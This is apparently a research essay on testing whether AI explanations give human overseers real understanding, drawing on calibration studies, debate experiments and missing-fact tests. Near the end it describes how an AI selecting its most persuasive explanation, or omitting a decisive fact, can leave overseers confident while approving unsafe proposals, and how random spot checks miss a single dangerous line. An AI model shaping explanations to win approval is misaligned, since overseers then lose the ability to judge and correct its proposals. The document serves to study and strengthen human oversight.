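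The judges' confidence after the debate was useful for deciding which judgments to keep. Of the judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in a group, 61.3 per cent were right. Among those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74 per cent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one more point and kept just 27.6 per cent of the judgments. Judgments below 85 must have been right about 56 per cent of the time, about 19 points less than those at or above it.

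If a rating of 85 means an 85 per cent chance of being right, people who gave ratings of 85 or more were still too sure, because they were right only 75 per cent of the time. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so not everyone will have meant a probability, but the pattern matches the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found at the top of the scale. A rule that lets an overseer approve alone when they are 85 per cent sure would let through far more mistakes than its designers intended, unless the designers correct the ratings first.

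Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help either. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated long answers from a language model that they were told was right most of the time but not always. They could research the claims online, and one group also received guidance from the same model on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People may have looked for support for an answer they already expected to be right.

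This was confidence in the AI rather than in their own judgment, but the two go together for an overseer who is inclined to approve. The tester should therefore ask overseers how confident they are before and after each reply to a request for information. If their confidence rises as much for wrong proposals as for right ones, the requests are reassuring them without informing them.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment that had seemed to show people successfully questioning a model about facts. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also suggests that people did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's, rather than by questioning it.

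In another study of 192 people, the researchers tested a remedy. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. That may still be a good trade-off for an overseer whose main job is to catch errors. The tester can measure both sides of it by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong proposals.

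### What reduces the excess

The easiest remedy is to have overseers explain the case before they rate their confidence. In the file case, the user would close the assistant's paragraph and write down what the script does from when it starts until the files are gone, and what on her machine it depends on. The tester would then mark her account against a list of the facts that matter. If people's ratings match these marks better after writing than before, writing helped them see which explanations they had understood. If the ratings fall but don't match the marks any better, writing only made people less confident.

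The effect depends on effort. Writing an account lowered felt understanding by 0.65 points out of 7 in Chromik and colleagues' moderated study, but by only 0.14 points online, which was too little to distinguish from chance. A box that a busy overseer can fill with a few vague words would probably do nothing. The study measured felt understanding, so it doesn't show that writing makes people's confidence in their answers more accurate. A tester can check this by requiring an account in a random half of the cases and comparing the area under the type 2 ROC curve between the two halves.

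Overseers might also judge their understanding more accurately if they waited before rating their confidence. Memory researchers have found that people are more accurate at predicting what they will remember some time after studying than immediately afterwards, while the material is fresh. An explanation still on the screen could similarly make overseers think they understand more than they do. But remembering a list of words differs from judging a script, and a delay would lengthen every review. I think a small trial would be worthwhile, in which half the overseers rate their confidence at once and the others rate it after working on something else, with the explanation out of sight.

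Feedback on whether answers were right has clearer effects. In Chromik and colleagues' work, people rated their understanding lower after seeing their test results, by 0.37 points in the moderated study and 0.99 points online. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence moved less toward the AI's when they learned after every prediction whether it was right. After they stopped working with the AI, the confidence of people without feedback was still closer to the AI's than at the start, but this was not reliably true of people who had received feedback.

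However, feedback does not always improve later decisions. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked people to make 20 income predictions and gave them feedback on each answer and on whether they were overconfident. In the first study, 90.6 per cent of the 128 participants were overconfident. In the second, 159 people received similar feedback and then made 20 more predictions, with or without an AI. Those who worked without one became neither more accurate nor better calibrated, as measured by expected calibration error. People who first answered alone and then saw the AI's advice improved in both accuracy and calibration, but Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive agreement with the AI's answers and confidence.

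Another possibility is to give people feedback on how they use the AI. Maier and colleagues tested this with 704 people who used a language model while practising exercises such as adding and multiplying fractions. The assistant normally gave only general guidance, but supplied the full answer to anyone who asked. Between exercises, some participants saw a message that described how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning, and prompted them to check their understanding of the next exercises. Everyone then took a test without AI.

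The message cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of success in the test by about half (1.51). Offering points for using less help had no detectable effect on either. People who saw the message did more of the work themselves and learned more, but it did not measurably improve their estimates of their own performance or their metacognitive sensitivity, which is their ability to tell which of their answers were right. An organisation could use such messages to keep its overseers in practice, but it would still need another way to find the cases they have misunderstood.

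## Deciding whether the results show that knowledge was transferred

Suppose overseers who read the AI's explanations can tell which of their own answers are wrong better than overseers who read none. A tester might then argue as follows:

1. People who understand a case can use that understanding to notice when they are probably wrong about it.
2. Overseers who read the explanations noticed their probable mistakes better than the others did.
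3. So the explanations gave them understanding.

Better self-judgment after an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation transferred knowledge, because other things can also make people better at noticing their mistakes. It can still make that conclusion more likely, depending on how common those other causes are. Suppose a tester initially gives an explanation a 50 per cent chance of transferring knowledge, and explanations that do transfer knowledge improve self-judgment in 80 per cent of tests. If explanations that transfer nothing improve it in 20 per cent of tests, seeing an improvement should raise the tester's probability to 80 per cent. If they improve it in 60 per cent of tests, the probability should rise only to 57 per cent.

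### Whether understanding reveals mistakes

There is good evidence that understanding something helps people judge how well they understand it. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (Wiley, George and Griffin, 2025) attributes this to the mental model a reader builds of what a text describes. Readers judge their understanding well when they rely on that model, for example by noticing that they can't say how one step leads to the next, but badly when they rely on the length of the text or the familiarity of the topic.

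In one experiment, 188 students read six textbook excerpts on topics such as how caves form. After each excerpt, they predicted how many of five questions they would get right. Answering required inferences that the text did not spell out. Half the students sketched the processes while reading. They scored about 40 per cent, against 36 per cent for the others, and their predictions matched their scores better from topic to topic. Among students who said they had judged themselves by whether they could explain or connect the ideas, the average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.25, against 0.11 for the rest. Even 0.25 is low, so people who understand something may still make little use of that understanding when judging themselves.

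People can also get better at judging what they know without receiving any new information. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* reports that adults' judgments of which texts they had learned well usually have a gamma correlation of about 0.27 with their test scores. When they wrote a few keywords for each text some time after reading it, the correlation rose to about 0.70. An explanation that makes overseers stop and restate the case might help in the same way, whatever it contains. To rule this out, the tester can have all groups write keywords before rating their confidence. If the explanation group's self-judgments are still more accurate, the keyword exercise can't be the reason.

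More information can make people worse at judging their own knowledge. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 students to diagnose imaginary patients. Some studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes before starting, some kept the sheet throughout, and some never saw it. Students who studied it briefly were overconfident by about 33 percentage points, compared with 16 for those who never saw it, and their accuracy was 9 points lower. When the same students diagnosed more patients and could ask for additional symptoms, those who had studied the sheet briefly asked least often.

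Students who kept the sheet were overconfident by only about 6 points in the first set of cases, but they were no more accurate than students who had never seen it. A tester who measured only calibration would have concluded that the sheet taught them about the cases. They may have been less overconfident because seeing the list reminded them how many diseases begin with a fever.

### Better self-judgment without better judgment

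The main counterexample to the tester's argument is *Knowing (Not) to Know*, in which charts of an AI's logic made estate agents less overconfident but not measurably better at pricing flats. The agents didn't seem to learn about the AI either, since those who had seen the charts were no better at guessing the price it would predict for each flat. The charts also had no detectable effect on how much weight agents gave each feature in their own prices, or how much they thought the AI gave it. With only four flats per agent, small effects could have gone unnoticed.

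One interpretation is that the agents learned nothing about the task from the charts. They started out far too confident, so anything that lowered their confidence would have made it more accurate. Accuracy that depends on where the agents started is hardly knowledge. The researchers also warn that explanations based on spurious patterns could shift confidence in the wrong direction.

On the other reading, the agents learned where their own judgment fails. That knowledge is relevant to whether they keep a flat or hand it over, and they could use it without help, so it fits the definition of knowledge transfer. It is also enough for them to decline a flat, just as someone who reads a language badly can know to give a contract in that language to a translator without first learning the language.

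The choice between these readings depends on whether confidence fell where it should have. Among the finance workers in the second experiment, it fell by 6.5 points on hard loans and by 3.6 on easy ones, where they were already underconfident. If the fall on easy loans measures general discouragement, then discouragement also explains 3.6 points of the fall on hard loans, and the remaining 2.9 points are evidence of knowledge about particular cases. Both readings are therefore partly right, but the second describes the smaller part of the effect.

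Even a large improvement in overseers' knowledge of their own limits would have limited value for oversight. An overseer who has learned only those limits can pass the scripts they don't understand to a colleague, but can't find the command that will crash the machine. The tester should therefore report whether an explanation taught overseers about the scripts or only about their own limits.

### Three kinds of knowledge

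An explanation may give an overseer facts about the case, an idea of how the AI works, or a sense of where their own judgment fails, and each kind of knowledge needs its own test.

| What the overseer learns | Example | How to test it | What it helps the overseer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the case | The script uses a command that version 1.0 doesn't have | Ask something that follows from the fact but isn't in the text | Approve the action, or refuse it because of a fault |
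| How the AI works | The assistant never checks which version a machine runs | Ask what the AI will propose in new cases, and where it will go wrong | Decide how far to trust a proposal |
| Where their own judgment fails | "I can't tell whether a script that changes permissions is safe" | Compare confidence with correctness, case by case | Pass the case on or ask for more |

Questions about the facts should go beyond the text, because overseers can repeat a sentence they haven't understood. Carro and colleagues had some judges read one of their debates and then answer a question about a related claim. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe this as a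 benefit that transfers, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) measured what people learn from an AI separately from what they learn about it. They had 288 people predict house prices with an AI's help. People had learned from the AI if they later made better predictions without it, and about the AI if they gave its advice a more suitable weight. Visible rules, especially a few simple ones, helped people learn from the AI. Hidden or more complicated rules helped people weight its advice, because they were less inclined to dismiss it wrongly.

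The best design depended on people's initial skill. Those who were poor at the task gained most from visible rules of moderate complexity. Those who were good at it did best when the rules were hidden, because they had less to learn from the AI and were more inclined to dismiss it. An average over all overseers could hide these opposite effects, so the tester should also report results by initial skill.

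Familiarity with the problem can matter in a similar way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who thought they might solve a problem with more time seemed especially likely to accept a wrong answer when they were also given a short account of where it came from. People who couldn't solve the problem at all did better with most kinds of explanation than with the answer alone.

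Giving advice a better weight doesn't require knowing how the AI works. People could do it by trusting the AI more across the board, or by trusting themselves less. If a person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's estimate in an average of the two is

*w* = *σ*²(person) / [*σ*²(person) + *σ*²(AI)],

where *σ* is the typical size of the error. Suppose a person is typically wrong by €20,000 and the AI by €10,000. The AI's estimate should then get a weight of 0.8. People who think their own error is only €10,000 will give it 0.5, and so will people who judge themselves correctly but think the AI's error is €20,000. An explanation that moves the weight to 0.8 may have corrected either mistake. To find out which, the tester has to ask people how accurate they expect to be and how accurate they expect the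 AI to be.

### Reading the pattern of results

Looking at the scores together helps show what an explanation changed. In the table below, accuracy means the ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, measured by d′. The share of right answers can rise just because overseers approve more often and the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether any method of oversight does better than simply deferring to the AI, which here means approving everything and gives a d′ of zero.

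Efficiency is sensitivity relative to skill, so accuracy, sensitivity and efficiency can change only in certain combinations. If accuracy stays the same and sensitivity rises, efficiency rises too. If accuracy rises and sensitivity doesn't, efficiency falls. If no score falls, eight patterns remain.

| Accuracy | Calibration | Sensitivity | Efficiency | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
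| Same | Same | Same | Same | No sign of any transfer |
| Same | Up | Same | Same | General discouragement, which a warning could also produce |
| Same | Same | Up | Up | Knowledge of where one's own judgment fails, or confidence copied from the AI |
| Same | Up | Up | Up | As above, with stated confidence also closer to the truth |
| Up | Same | Up | Same | Real learning about the cases that leaves self-knowledge unchanged |
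| Up | Up | Up | Same | Real learning; accuracy may simply have risen to meet confidence that was too high |
| Up | Same | Up | Up | Learning about the cases and about one's own limits, with overall over- or underconfidence remaining |
| Up | Up | Up | Up | The best evidence that the explanation gave both kinds of knowledge |

Learning can leave calibration unchanged because confidence often grows along with skill. If overseers' accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent and their confidence rises from 78 to 88 per cent, they have learned something but are still overconfident by 8 percentage points. Similarly, Wiley and colleagues found that sketching improved students' scores and their sense of which topics they had understood, but made no reliable difference to their overconfidence.

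Sensitivity or efficiency can rise because overseers copied the AI's confidence or because the mix of easy and hard cases changed, so the earlier checks for both are still needed. The scores also don't measure whether overseers learned how the AI works. Testing that requires the separate questions described above.

Finding no significant difference isn't enough to conclude that overconfidence stayed the same, because a small test can miss real changes. The tester can decide beforehand how large a change would matter, such as a 5-point change in overconfidence, and then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a change that large.

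### Removing a decisive fact

Even the best pattern of results doesn't show whether overseers would notice if an explanation lacked something they needed. To find out, a tester can write a second version of each case's explanation, replacing a fact that the right answer depends on with a true but useless sentence of the same length. Each overseer sees some cases with the full explanation and others with the fact missing, and a computer randomly chooses which version they get for each case.

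The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 85% | 84% | −1 point |
| Decisive fact missing | 58% | 81% | 23 points |

Removing the fact lowered accuracy by 27 points and confidence by only 3. The overseers used the fact when they had it, so the full explanation transferred knowledge about the case. But they didn't know they needed it, since they were about 80 per cent sure after reading either version. Their calibration looked good only because the full explanation was usually enough. An ordinary test could easily miss this. If one explanation in ten lacked a decisive fact, overseers would be right 82.3 per cent of the time and 83.7 per cent confident on average, so they would appear overconfident by only 1.4 points.

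If confidence had fallen to about 60 per cent, that would have suggested that the overseers knew what the decision depended on. The tester should also check whether the overseers ask for the missing fact. As a comparison, the tester can remove an unimportant fact from other explanations. If confidence falls just as far for those explanations, the overseers are reacting to gaps or awkward writing without knowing which gaps matter.

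The tester needs to remove every trace of the fact, including restatements and hints. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight versions of a language-model judge on clinical notes. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version, and a score of 0.5 meant the judge couldn't tell them apart. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was missing content. The best judge scored 0.69 when a fact was completely removed and 0.53 when a restatement of it remained. An organisation therefore can't assume that a second AI will spot the omissions its overseers miss.

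The test is fair only if an overseer could have expected the missing fact. For example, a user who understands that a script depends on the operating system will wonder which version it was written for, even if the explanation never mentions versions. The tester should therefore leave out facts that a competent specialist would ask about, and can check this by giving the shortened explanations to a few specialists. An overseer who fails the test may still have learned something, but didn't learn what the decision depends on.

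An experiment with people suggests that many overseers would fail. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others read the neutral point and the three arguments for one side. Merging was recommended by 55 per cent of those who read the full text, about 88 per cent of those who read only the arguments for it and 23 per cent of those who read only the arguments against.

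An equivalence test showed that people with half the information and people with all of it gave practically the same ratings of how adequate their information was and how competent they felt to decide. Those with half the information were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. After some of them read the missing arguments, their confidence fell from 71 to 67.

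The school question had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that anyone was overconfident. The shorter texts were also one-sided, which may be why they made people more confident. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that readers could not have known about the missing arguments. Removing single facts from cases with settled answers avoids the first two problems, and choosing facts that a specialist would ask about reduces the third.

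### When the explainer selects what to show

Overseers who are well calibrated on ordinary cases may become poorly calibrated when the AI system, or its designer, chooses what goes into an explanation. Overseers base their confidence in their answers partly on how complete and coherent the explanation seems. If they have learned how often convincing explanations accompany sound proposals, their confidence will be accurate only while that frequency stays the same, and whoever chooses the text can change it.

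Suppose an AI's proposals are safe 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation seems convincing for 90 per cent of the safe proposals and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. A convincing explanation then means that the proposal is safe with probability

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92.

When the system writes one explanation per proposal, an overseer who is 92 per cent confident that a convincingly explained proposal is safe is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the system instead writes seven independent drafts and shows the most convincing. Nearly every safe proposal will then get a convincing explanation. But if each draft for an unsafe proposal has a 30 per cent chance of being convincing, so will 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92 per cent, of the unsafe proposals. The probability that a convincingly explained proposal is safe falls to 81 per cent, but an overseer who doesn't know about the extra drafts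 will still be 92 per cent confident.

Such selection can happen without intent to deceive. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* points out that developers train language models on the explanations people prefer, which may make the models' explanations too convincing.

Telling overseers about the selection may not be enough. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had people estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had answered questions showing that they knew this rule.

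Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 110 and 150. The two numbers they can't see must be below 100, and are 70 on average, so the best estimate is (500 + 140)/6, or about 107. Many participants just averaged the numbers they saw, which would give 125 here. When Enke made the arithmetic harder, more people ignored the missing numbers, even though inferring them was no harder. An overseer who is struggling with a technical paragraph may similarly forget to ask what it leaves out.

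An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they couldn't see cut participants' error by about half. A tester could put a similar line under each explanation, such as "What would you need to know that isn't here?", and use the missing-fact test to see whether it helps. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that such prompts work, but only if someone thinks to provide them.

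The tester should also include explanations chosen to win approval, because a test with only ordinary explanations can't show how overseers would cope with them. In some cases, the AI can write several explanations and the tester can show the one that pilot readers found most persuasive. If overseers are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when they read ordinary explanations, but not when they read these, their confidence depended on how the AI chose to present the case.

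Overseers need some evidence from outside the explainer's control. An opposing adviser may bring up what the explainer left out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AIs or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Their final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after a conversation with one adviser.

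Overseers can also check parts of a proposal themselves. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue that a check should count as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. In their example, an AI says a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and at least one conflict, the check has at least a 5 per cent chance of exposing a conflict, whatever explanation the AI gives.

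Random checks work well when a bad proposal has errors in many places, but poorly when it has only one. An overseer who checks 20 random lines of a 200-line script will miss a single dangerous line 90 per cent of the time. Adding checks also leads overseers to reject more sound proposals, because people make mistakes while checking. If an overseer carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time and rejects the script after any apparent failure, they will accept a safe script only 67 per cent of the time after 20 checks.

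An overseer who knows which lines are dangerous can check those first and will need far fewer checks. But if the overseer learned which lines to check from the AI's explanation, the AI has influenced the check too.
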